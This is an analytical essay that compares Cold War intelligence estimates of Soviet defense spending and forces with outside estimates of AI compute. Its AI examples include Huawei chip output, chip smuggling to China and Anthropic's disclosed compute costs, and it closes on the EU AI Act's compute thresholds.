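The CIA's revised figure of 11 to 13 percent fell near the bottom of Marshall's range. Marshall had identified the right problem, but his range was also easier to get right because its top was twice its bottom.

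The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, also tended to be more pessimistic than the CIA. In March 1980 it joined the military services in a dissent arguing that Soviet leaders might now believe they had nuclear superiority. The two agencies' spending estimates were closer than their public rivalry suggested. The CIA's *Your Meeting with Your Military-Economic Advisory Panel (MEAP), 21 March 1984* (1984), a briefing book for the agency's director, lists their differences among the issues causing most concern, but describes the estimates as "in essential agreement" where they measured comparable things.

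Some senior CIA officials also suspected that the agency's figures were too low. Robert Gates, who ran its analysis in the early 1980s, later recalled believing "instinctively" that the burden was between 25 and 40 percent, when the CIA's figure was 14 to 16 percent (quoted in Long 2018, *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*). By 1986 the CIA had raised its estimate for the late 1970s and early 1980s to 16 to 18 percent, at least partly because it was now also counting costs such as aid to Soviet allies (Long 2018).

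### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival to that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Members of a presidential advisory board had proposed the exercise because they thought recent estimates were complacent, and Bush's predecessor had turned it down. Team B saw the same secret data as the official estimators, but the proposal called for people with a more skeptical view of Soviet aims, so their general conclusion was predictable.

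Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also predicted a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. It denied that the needs of the civilian economy were restraining Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Garthoff was writing in a volume published by the CIA, which Team B had attacked, but any loyalty to the agency would not change the number of bombers.

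Team B made a more basic mistake about submarine detection. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B considered this ominous. If analysts treat both evidence and the lack of it as grounds for alarm, nothing they observe can lower their estimate.

Team B's conclusions soon leaked to the press, and the exercise ended without a thorough debate between the two sides. According to Garthoff, the exercise had little direct effect on later estimates of Soviet forces. It did make some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious, and it encouraged Air Force intelligence officers who already agreed with Team B.

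### Errors in both directions

If institutional interest had caused most of the errors, the estimates should have been too high throughout the Cold War. Garthoff's figures show otherwise.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Refueling tankers by 1960–61, made in 1956 | 350–400 | About 70 |
| ICBMs by mid-1965, made by the Air Force in 1961 | Up to 1,150 | 209 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970, main estimate in 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
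| ICBMs by mid-1970, made by the Air Force in 1964 | 600–900 | 1,371 |
| Backfire bombers by 1984, made by Team B in 1976 | 500 | 235 |

The Air Force gave higher missile figures than the other agencies in both 1961 and 1964, but its 1961 forecast was more than five times too high and its 1964 forecast was too low. Its interest in a large Soviet threat helps explain why its figures were higher than the others, but not why every agency's 1964 forecast was too low.

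The 1960s forecasts of Soviet missile forces were too low mainly because the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. That assumption outweighed a general preference for pessimism. Many intelligence officers thought that underestimating the Soviets could lead to defeat, while overestimating them would only make the United States spend too much on defense. Garthoff also thinks the low forecasts contributed to the alarm of the 1970s that produced Team B.

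The CIA's spending estimates also erred in both directions. Its estimate of the defense burden was too low until 1976, and its estimate of spending growth was then too high until 1983.

Recording dissents helps readers notice a mistaken assumption only if at least one participant doesn't share it. The dissents recorded in 1961 showed that the Army and Navy expected far fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did. But no agency's dissent in 1964 gave a high enough estimate.

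### The slowdown and the advisory panel

The CIA's 1983 announcement that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing came at an awkward time for the Pentagon. American procurement was rising quickly and was closer to the dollar cost of Soviet procurement than at any time in the previous ten years. The CIA briefing book describes the Pentagon as greatly concerned about how readers would react, which is a concern about the finding's political effect rather than its accuracy.

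The agency's publication of the finding was delayed partly because senior officials had resisted it. A reorganization had also left fewer analysts to estimate Soviet spending, which made the 1982 update slower and more difficult than earlier ones.

The Military-Economic Advisory Panel pointed this out in July 1983. Its members were outside economists and defense specialists, including Becker, who had access to the CIA's secret data and methods. The CIA says the panel was created in 1976, though Long gives 1972. Five members reviewed the spending estimates and interviewed CIA analysts, academic critics, congressional staff and Pentagon officials.

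The panel thought the CIA did an excellent job overall but found "very little foundation" for its estimate of military research. This was a serious weakness, because the CIA estimated that annual Soviet defense spending had risen by 11.2 billion rubles between 1976 and 1981, and research accounted for 4.9 billion of that increase. The panel recommended leaving research out of comparisons with the United States until the agency had a better method.

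The panel also tested some of the CIA's ruble-dollar ratios against Soviet export prices. For nine Soviet trucks, the CIA's average ratio was 0.37 rubles per dollar, but export prices implied 1.27. The CIA argued that Moscow often discounted its exports to compete abroad, which would raise the ratio based on export prices. The panel still found the more than threefold gap alarming.

The panel's most useful warning was that purchases could be flat either because Soviet leaders had decided to buy less or because factories were using more resources to deliver the same number of weapons. The CIA valued weapons in 1970 prices when the military received them. If a factory needed more labor and materials to build each tank, the cost to the Soviet economy would rise but the CIA's figure would not. The panel admitted that it did not know which explanation for the slowdown was true. Critics who thought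 the burden was still growing could therefore be right even if the CIA's procurement figures were accurate.

The panel rejected several common criticisms, not always convincingly. It said the complaint about pricing Soviet soldiers at American pay rates was groundless, although the CIA's own calculations had shown that the choice of pay rates mattered.

The panel also found that both sides in Washington misused the figures. Supporters of larger American defense budgets emphasized the dollar comparison but distrusted the ruble estimates of the burden, while opponents tended to doubt the dollar comparison. Some congressional staff believed the CIA could make its dollar figures support any story an administration wanted. The panel advised the agency to publish more, explain its methods better and seek the right to approve the Pentagon's descriptions of the Soviet threat.

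The panel's independence had limits. The CIA's director had created it, and the agency valued it partly as an answer to outside critics. The 1983 review covered prices but not the counts of weapons and soldiers. Although the panel met twice a year, the CIA didn't notice the procurement plateau until 1982.

### Silence and false figures

Soviet secrecy worked best for things outsiders could not observe directly, such as prices, plans, research and work inside factories. It could not hide missile silos, test flights or submarines in port for long, nor could it fully hide living standards. In 1967 the CIA economist Gertrude Schroeder, posted temporarily to Moscow, dressed as an ordinary Soviet woman and went shopping. She concluded that the agency's ruble-dollar ratios for most consumer goods were far too low and made Soviet consumers look better off than they were.

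Openness would not have solved every problem. Long cites a study from the 1950s in which RAND researchers had the US Air Force's official budget but could assign only about half of it to particular missions; the rest was overhead.

If a government publishes nothing, estimators have a wide range. A false figure can shift the whole range, as happened when CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim about mass-producing ICBMs. But outsiders can check a false figure against other evidence, and may learn something they would not have learned if the government had published nothing.

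According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of AI chips, and it could be found only because both countries published figures.

Official figures can also be false without any plan to deceive foreigners. Soviet planners measured the output of glass factories by area, so managers met their targets by making thinner glass, which broke more often. But Khrushchev's figure for the size of the armed forces in 1960 was more accurate than the American estimate. An estimator can't accept or reject a number just because a government published it.

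An official Chinese figure for AI compute may be honest, but it is uncertain by a factor of two until someone establishes which number format it uses. The figure comes from a speech on a Chinese government website, which a reader of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pointed out. The speech gave the country's total as 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100 equivalents if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations.

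### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from its supplies or rely on people who have seen its plans. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, uses stockpiled silicon and factory capacity in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The Decoder reports that the firm estimated shipments of 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI estimated the 2026 total from how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support.

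Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* and The Japan Times reported figures from unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans. The figures are for dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip.

| Source | Date | Output in 2025 | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 chips | No figure |
| People familiar with the plans | September 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | Up to 1.6 million dies |
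| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |

The two figures for 2026 look almost the same, but one counts dies and the other counts chips. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies. The people familiar with the plans expected about 600,000 910Cs, which would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies. The other 400,000 dies would make 200,000 to 400,000 more chips, depending on how many dies each one needed. The total would be 0.8 to 1 million chips, far below Epoch AI's estimate. The figures also include dies already in stock and reflect Huawei's guesses about how many would be defective, according to IEEE ComSoc.

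Once both figures are in chips, the remaining gap comes from differences in the evidence used. Epoch AI's later estimate includes 750,000 of a newer chip, the 950PR, which probably doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is short of. That number comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, so the total's match with another press report, in which Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, is weak confirmation. The close match for 2025 may not be independent either, because Epoch AI's Huawei sales data rely on outside analysts.

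Revenue offers a rough check on the production estimate of 1.5 million chips. Dividing the $12 billion in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* by that estimate gives an average of $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, a more capable version of the new chip, and at that price $12 billion would cover only 600,000 chips. Most of Huawei's chips may be much cheaper, or Huawei may keep many for its own cloud business, but the production estimate could also be too high.

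The choice of unit makes an even larger difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would be 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. A writer could use the same estimate to describe Huawei as a serious rival by counting chips or a minor one by counting computing power.

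Comparisons based on company statements also depend on which market they cover. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes the Huawei executive Eric Xu as claiming in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to gather. Xu's claim is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already said that its business in China had "dropped to zero".

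### DeepSeek's hardware and smuggled chips

An argument about the Chinese developer DeepSeek was also largely about definitions. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model described a final training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent investment fund had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, roughly 24 times as many. Both figures could be right, because the company's figure covers a single training run, while the outside estimate covers everything available for research, customers and the fund's own work.

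Estimates of smuggling differ more because they rely on different evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its estimates with earlier ones from ChinaTalk and from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimator | Period | Chips | H100e | 90 percent interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
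| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23 percent higher in chips. The rest of the H100e gap is because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest models. ChinaTalk counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older and weaker. This raised ChinaTalk's H100e total and so narrowed the gap.

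Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, discounted them for error and scaled them up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e. It then multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

Both calculations rest on weak evidence. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100e, and nine-tenths of that comes from an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about chips missing from a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25 percent of diverted chips, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for a rate between 10 and 80 percent. The result differs by a factor of eight between the two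 ends of that range. For the dealers, Epoch AI used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per dealer each year.

Averaging the two calculations gave a narrower interval than either gave alone. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, but some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

One new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate of compute smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

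Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates of China's total compute comes from what they count. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e includes about 1 million in foreign data centers that Chinese companies can use remotely. Without those, its total is 1.8 million. Epoch AI, which doesn't count remote access, estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled and describes them as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million.

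### Who gains from which number

Most groups with an interest in AI compute want some numbers to be high and others low. Supporters of export controls benefit from low estimates of Huawei's output, which suggest that the controls work, and from high estimates of smuggling, which suggest that enforcement should be stricter. Nvidia benefits if Washington believes that the controls are handing China's market to Huawei. Huawei also benefits from that belief, because it attracts customers, so agreement between the two companies is weak evidence that the belief is true.

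AI labs can impress investors with a large total stock of chips, but a law with a compute threshold gives them a reason to prefer low figures for any one model. DeepSeek's low figure made the company look efficient and its access to restricted chips look less important. Investors can profit from news of high or low figures. Shares in two Chinese chipmakers rose more than 4 percent when Huawei's production targets were reported, while the rest of the market was almost flat.

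Uncertainty can help advocates of regulation. ChinaTalk argues that its estimate should not have required so much guesswork, and that cloud companies should therefore have to identify their customers. The argument is sound, but it also means that a wide interval supports the policy ChinaTalk wants.

Independent researchers have fewer financial reasons to favor a result, though they can still become attached to their earlier figures. Publishing their methods helps others find mistakes and makes those mistakes harder to ignore. Epoch AI (2026) announced in April that it had overstated the total in its chip ownership data by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from another category. Outside critics of the CIA's ruble prices could not have found such an error.

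But published methods are easy to copy. ChinaTalk based its smuggling figure for 2024 on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of the same work to model the dealers. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

A range avoids false precision, but a very wide one gives policymakers little to act on. In 1970 the American agencies projected between 1,350 and 2,100 Soviet ICBMs. The eventual number, 1,601, fell inside that range, but Garthoff considers the range too broad to be of much use.

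Competing teams are most useful when they work from different evidence. Team B used the same data as the official estimators but held a different opinion of the Soviet Union. At ChinaTalk, one writer counted the chips China could have obtained, while another estimated how many it would need to train and run its models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The close match was partly luck, since the first estimate had a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

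## Comparing estimates with figures released later

Outsiders can test their estimates when the government or company they study publishes its own figures. Moscow began to release more military data in 1987, and some AI companies have recently disclosed their accounts to investors. But later figures aren't necessarily true. The Soviet government published a defense budget throughout the Cold War, and for much of that time it was false.

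### The Soviet budget before and after 1989

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the official Soviet budget gave defense 17 to 18 billion rubles a year. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls the defense burden these figures implied "a transparent lie". The 1980 figure was 2.8 percent of Soviet output, even though the Soviet armed forces rivaled America's.

Two former Soviet officials later explained that the government had disguised its defense spending by moving weapons purchases and military research to budget headings for the civilian economy. The published figure therefore covered mainly the upkeep of the forces. The government did this to influence arms control talks, in which it kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets. The practice was already old by then. The officials put defense spending in 1960 at 15.3 billion rubles, compared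 with 9.3 billion in the published budget.

On 30 May 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a new total for that year's defense spending, 77.3 billion rubles. Harrison gives a figure for 1980 on the same basis, which can be compared with outsiders' estimates for that year.

| Figure for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9% |
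| Soviet budget on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent economist | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

SIPRI's estimate almost exactly matched the Soviet government's new total, and the CIA's was nearly twice as high. But SIPRI started from the official budget and added parts of other budget headings, and the government also built its total from items in the state budget. The two figures could therefore agree while both left out costs that never appeared in the budget as defense.

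Subsidies were the largest of these costs. The state sold weapons to its own armed forces below cost. Steinberg identified three sources that covered the difference in 1988: 20.4 billion rubles of direct subsidies to the arms industry, 3.8 billion from the industry's civilian products and 20.5 billion from its suppliers. Weapons that cost the defense ministry 34.2 billion rubles therefore cost the economy 78.9 billion, or 2.3 times as much.

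Adding Steinberg's 44.7 billion rubles of subsidies to the 1989 budget gives 122 billion. The two former officials also listed up to 15 billion rubles of items that most countries would also have left out of their defense accounts, such as reserves for wartime industrial mobilization. Including these brings the total to as much as 137 billion, though some costs may be counted twice. CIA analysts thought the true figure for 1989 could be 130 to 160 billion. Steinberg, after talking to officials and former factory managers in Moscow, could not arrive at a figure above 133 billion.

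Whether the CIA's estimates were about right or far too high depends on the prices used. As estimates of what the defense ministry paid, they were nearly double the later Soviet figures. The CIA mostly wanted to know how much of a burden defense was on the economy, and for that purpose the total should include the subsidies. But the evidence for the subsidies is weaker than a published budget, and the CIA produced its 1989 range after Gorbachev's announcement, as an interpretation of it, so the announcement cannot be used to test that range.

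### How the 77.3 billion came about

According to the Hoover Institution, which holds the papers of the Soviet defense industry manager and arms negotiator Vitalii Kataev, officials argued about the new figure. Gorbachev wanted to persuade the West that the Soviet Union was no threat, and the implausible budget made that harder. In November 1986 the party leadership resolved to be more open about military matters. Five months later the state planning board still considered it "impermissible" to publish the true number.

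Oleg Beliakov, a senior party official responsible for the defense industry, suggested constructing a defense spending figure that would include the roughly 20 billion rubles already published and, as a share of output, be "not worse" than in the developed capitalist countries. The 1989 figure met both conditions. It included the old 20.2 billion rubles as one component and came to 8.4 percent of Soviet output, against 5.9 percent for the United States. The match is a reason not to treat the figure as a neutral measurement, though it doesn't prove that officials worked backward from Beliakov's conditions.

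Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure because he thought the true figure would look too small. He expected foreigners to disbelieve it and ask about wages, prices and the value of the ruble. He also expected buyers of Soviet weapons to offer less once they learned how little the weapons cost to make. He even thought it useful that foreigners exaggerated Soviet military spending, because this helped to excuse the country's low standard of living.

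Seven senior officials repeated his objections in a memorandum in the summer of 1987. They cited the CIA's estimate that defense took 15 to 17 percent of output as evidence that the published budget was not credible. They proposed waiting two or three years for a price reform that would make comparison with the United States possible. The reform never happened, but the government still published a figure.

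Soviet leaders may not have known the true total themselves. Russian military sources said that four people had access to it, and Gorbachev remembered "two or three". Even someone who had seen all the defense ministry's figures might not have known what defense cost, because the ministry paid subsidized prices and conscripts earned very little. The ministry also withheld detailed military data from the statistical office, so the office could not account for defense consistently. CIA analysts suspected in 1989 that the government still had not worked out the full extent of the subsidies. Akhromeev's belief that the real figure was embarrassingly low makes sense if the total he saw used those artificial prices.

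If so, the Soviet government had no secret record of the true figure and would have had to estimate it, as outsiders had tried to do for decades.

### A document with a much higher figure

Harrison's paper is mainly about a document that, if accurate, would mean all the Western estimates were too low. The document puts Soviet defense spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles, 1.8 times the CIA's estimate and over 50 percent more than the highest estimate in the table. After removing pensions and other items that international accounting rules exclude, Harrison calculates a defense burden of more than a fifth of output, compared with Germany's 23 percent in 1939.

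The document is a photocopy of 13 typed pages, signed by Boris Konoplev, a party official from Perm. It is dated 7 January 1981, although Harrison's summary places it in 1982. Peter Wiles, a British economist who studied Soviet military spending, received it unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. He and Harrison thought it was probably genuine, but Wiles decided not to circulate it until someone had confirmed it or ten years had passed. Nobody confirmed it, and Harrison published it after Wiles's death.

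Its numbers are suspiciously tidy. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles in each of three successive years. Upkeep of the forces takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total, weapons 25 percent, and research and construction 10 percent each. Real spending rarely follows a plan that closely. Some of the sums are also slightly wrong, and the title refers to a five-year period although its dates cover six years.

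Wiles's explanation was that the defense ministry divided its money by fixed percentages, so the document showed the plan rather than the outcome. Harrison thinks it more likely that the ministry refused to give Konoplev's staff exact figures. The staff would then have calculated the ruble amounts from a total and some rough percentages.

Neither explanation accounts for the size of the total. The document's annual average for 1976 to 1980 exceeds the published 1989 budget by 70 billion rubles. Subsidized weapons explain little of this difference, because the two sources almost agree on weapons, at 37 and 35 billion rubles a year. The largest gap is in upkeep, at 59 billion in the document and 21 billion in the budget. According to Harrison's tables, the document also lists higher pay spending for the strategic missile forces than for the ground forces, which had several times as many people.

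Julian Cooper, another specialist on the Soviet economy, suggested that someone had repriced the budget using relative prices in dollars. That would make soldiers look expensive and weapons cheap, as in the CIA's dollar comparisons. Harrison accepts that this could explain the pattern, but the document doesn't mention such prices, and he doubts that anyone would have put such a sensitive calculation into a report for a party congress.

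Harrison scored the document out of ten on four tests of authenticity, giving it 7 for originality, 6 for completeness, 8 for its resemblance to other official papers and 0 for corroboration. He writes that the total, 21 out of 40, is about what one would get by tossing a coin. The lack of corroboration matters most for judging the CIA's estimates, because a figure that no other evidence supports can't show that an estimate was wrong.

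### Missiles, tanks and warheads

Physical counts make a cleaner test because they do not depend on prices. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and sent inspectors to check them. Further disclosures followed in talks on conventional forces and after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the outside estimate was higher than the later figure.

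| Quantity | Outside estimate | Later Soviet or Russian figure | Later figure ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense spending, 1980 | 94 billion rubles | 48.9 billion | 0.52 |
| Deployed SS-20 missile launchers | 441 | 405 | 0.92 |
| All SS-20 missiles, including stored ones | Up to 1,200 | About 650 | 0.54 |
| Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe | 51,500 | 59,470 | 1.15 |
| Nuclear warheads, 1986 | About 33,000 | 45,000 | 1.4 |
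| Highly enriched uranium | About 500–600 tons | Over 1,200 tons | About 2 |

The SS-20 was a mobile missile, but its launchers returned to fixed bases that satellites could photograph. The count of deployed launchers was within 9 percent of the treaty figure, and some of that gap may be a real reduction between the two dates. American agencies disagreed widely, however, about missiles in storage, and the estimate of up to 1,200 came from the DIA, at the high end of the range.

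The tank figures come from NATO in November 1988 and the Warsaw Pact in January 1989. The two alliances didn't count quite the same vehicles, so the error in the count itself is uncertain.

Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, gave the figures for warheads and uranium in 1993. Outsiders had underestimated both. Inspectors had not checked his warhead total, so it is weaker evidence than the missile count. Still, the errors were largest for weapons kept indoors and for nuclear material, as one would expect from the limits of satellite photography.

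The table leaves out the Soviet biological weapons program because there was no serious estimate of its size. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them, much of it through Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. Western agencies suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The program employed tens of thousands of people, but the agencies learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

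Satellites could photograph the buildings of the Soviet biological weapons program, but fermenters for vaccines and for weapons look much alike, even from inside. A list of errors in estimates therefore makes outside monitoring look better than it is, because the list includes only what somebody thought to estimate.

### AI estimates and company figures

So far, companies have published few figures about AI compute that outsiders had already estimated. The table also includes some looser comparisons, with the ratio defined as before.

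| Quantity | Outside figure | Company figure | Company ÷ outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per ChatGPT query | 0.3 watt-hours | 0.34 watt-hours | 1.13 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 1.18 |
| Training compute, Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.53 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 1.08 |
| Anthropic's other operating costs, 2025 | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.8 |
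| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2026 | About $9 billion | $8.945 billion | 0.99 |
| Anthropic's commitment to Amazon | Over $100 billion | $110 billion | Up to 1.1 |
| Anthropic's chip leases tied to Broadcom | About $36 billion | $161.2 billion | 4.5 |

The estimate of energy use per query is one of the better tests. Until early 2025, many writers repeated a figure of 3 watt-hours. That February, Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 from the likely size of the model and the power its chips would draw. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34. He didn't say what his figure included, which could easily matter more than the 13 percent difference between the two. In August, Google published a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to Gemini, along with a narrower figure of 0.10 that left out idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling.

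No equally good comparison exists for training compute, because developers who document their models usually do so at release, before anyone has had time to estimate the compute. The Qwen row instead comes from Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew. Even in that test, the company figure was calculated from published parameter and token counts, not measured.

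Estimates of power capacity can't yet be compared with later figures. Epoch AI noted in September 2026 that OpenAI was the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but this was a competitor's estimate. Epoch AI used the memo in its first estimate of how many chips Anthropic had, so the memo can't also be used to check that estimate. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each at the end of 2026, which either company could confirm or correct by publishing its capacity.

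### What the 2026 filings confirmed

Before Anthropic's accounts appeared, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 compute costs at $6.8 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report on the draft prospectus that gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure.

An error of 8 percent is impressive, but Epoch AI had started from press reports about Anthropic's internal finances. The comparison mainly shows that the leaks were accurate. It is weak evidence of how well someone could have estimated the same spending from satellite images and chip sales. The nearest equivalent in the Soviet case is the secret cost data that American agencies obtained before the 1976 revision.

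The estimate of costs other than compute was much less accurate. Epoch AI had estimated total expenses of $9.7 billion by adding a reported loss to reported revenue, which left $2.9 billion after compute for staff and everything else. The draft prospectus gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion, which leaves $5.3 billion. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because the reported loss used a measure that excludes depreciation and often pay in shares. An analyst using the $2.9 billion to infer the size of Anthropic's staff would have been badly misled.

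The reported compute figures for the first half of 2026 closely match the total released later, but the split between quarters was probably also slightly wrong. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic would spend about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. The filing, as EconoTimes reported, gives $8.945 billion for the two together. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the accounts from public reports by the investor platform Augment, puts first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion. That leaves $11.5 billion in revenue for the second quarter. Forlini put compute at 48 percent of that, or about $5.5 billion, so first-quarter compute spending would have been about $3.4 billion. The reported figure would then have been about $0.4 billion too low for the first quarter and $0.5 billion too high for the second.

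Future commitments were the hardest to observe. Augment reported a contract with Amazon worth over $100 billion, close to the $110 billion in the draft prospectus. It also reported a chip lease worth about $36 billion, while the prospectus lists $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom. The two lease figures may cover different deals and years, so Augment's wasn't necessarily wrong. But anyone who took the $36 billion lease as the total would have underestimated it by a factor of about 4.5.

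Lenders supplied more physical detail than either company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced $15.2 billion of debt for five data centers that will serve Anthropic, with a combined 1,428 MW of IT power. Investors lent the money before construction began, so outsiders knew in advance where the buildings would be and how much power they would have. Satellite images can later show whether the companies kept to these plans.

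The $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's filing looks like an ideal check on the number of chips Anthropic rents from it, but it isn't. The contract covers all of SpaceX's first Colossus site, which has about 300,000 H100e, and an unspecified part of Colossus 2. At $15 billion a year, the following totals are possible:

| Assumed price per H100e-hour | H100e rented |
|---|---|
| $1.95, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 | 878,000 |
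| $2.54, after a 30 percent rise | 675,000 |
| $5.71 | 300,000, the first site alone |

The two sites together had only about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Either Anthropic is paying well above the usual price, as Epoch AI suspects, or it is getting a lot of capacity that SpaceX added in 2026. Even with an exact figure for the payment, the chip count is uncertain by a factor of almost three because the price per H100e is unknown.

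The contract figure was also soon incomplete. Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to $45 billion, but Dina reports that Anthropic's agreements with xAI could be worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029.

### Companies that publish and companies that don't

A prospectus is better evidence than a Soviet budget because auditors examine the accounts and investors can sue over false statements. But a company that sells shares to the public is easier to estimate from outside. It has spent months showing its finances to banks and investors, and reporters have had many chances to learn the figures. A private company that isn't raising money, or a government laboratory, would leak less, so the 8 percent error in the estimate of Anthropic's compute spending may not apply to them.

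The labs also divide their compute differently. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, while research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's. An analyst who applies one lab's ratio to a lab that has published no accounts introduces an error that can't be detected from the first lab's accounts.

Estimates are already most uncertain for some of the labs that have disclosed the least. The table shows how wide Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals are for computing capacity at the end of 2025.

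| Lab | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.5 |
| Meta's lab | 2.7 |

SpaceXAI uses mostly its own large sites, which satellites can photograph, and OpenAI has published its power capacity. But Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to public companies whose accounts don't separate the lab's computing from everything else. Good results for Anthropic's spending are therefore weak evidence that the intervals for those two labs are wide enough.

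Even when a company's published figures confirm an outside estimate, that check goes out of date. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026 alone was almost $10 billion, more than for all of 2025.

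## What estimation error means for compute thresholds in law

An estimate of training compute that is wrong by a factor of three can still describe an industry fairly well. It is much less useful when a law imposes duties on every model trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP, because someone then has to decide whether a particular model is over the threshold. The European Union and three American states have passed such laws. All of them leave that decision to the developer, and outsiders who want to check it have to rely on estimates.

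### Four laws, two thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before they start. The notice, which goes to the Commission and not to the public, must give the FLOP figure to two significant digits and explain the calculation.

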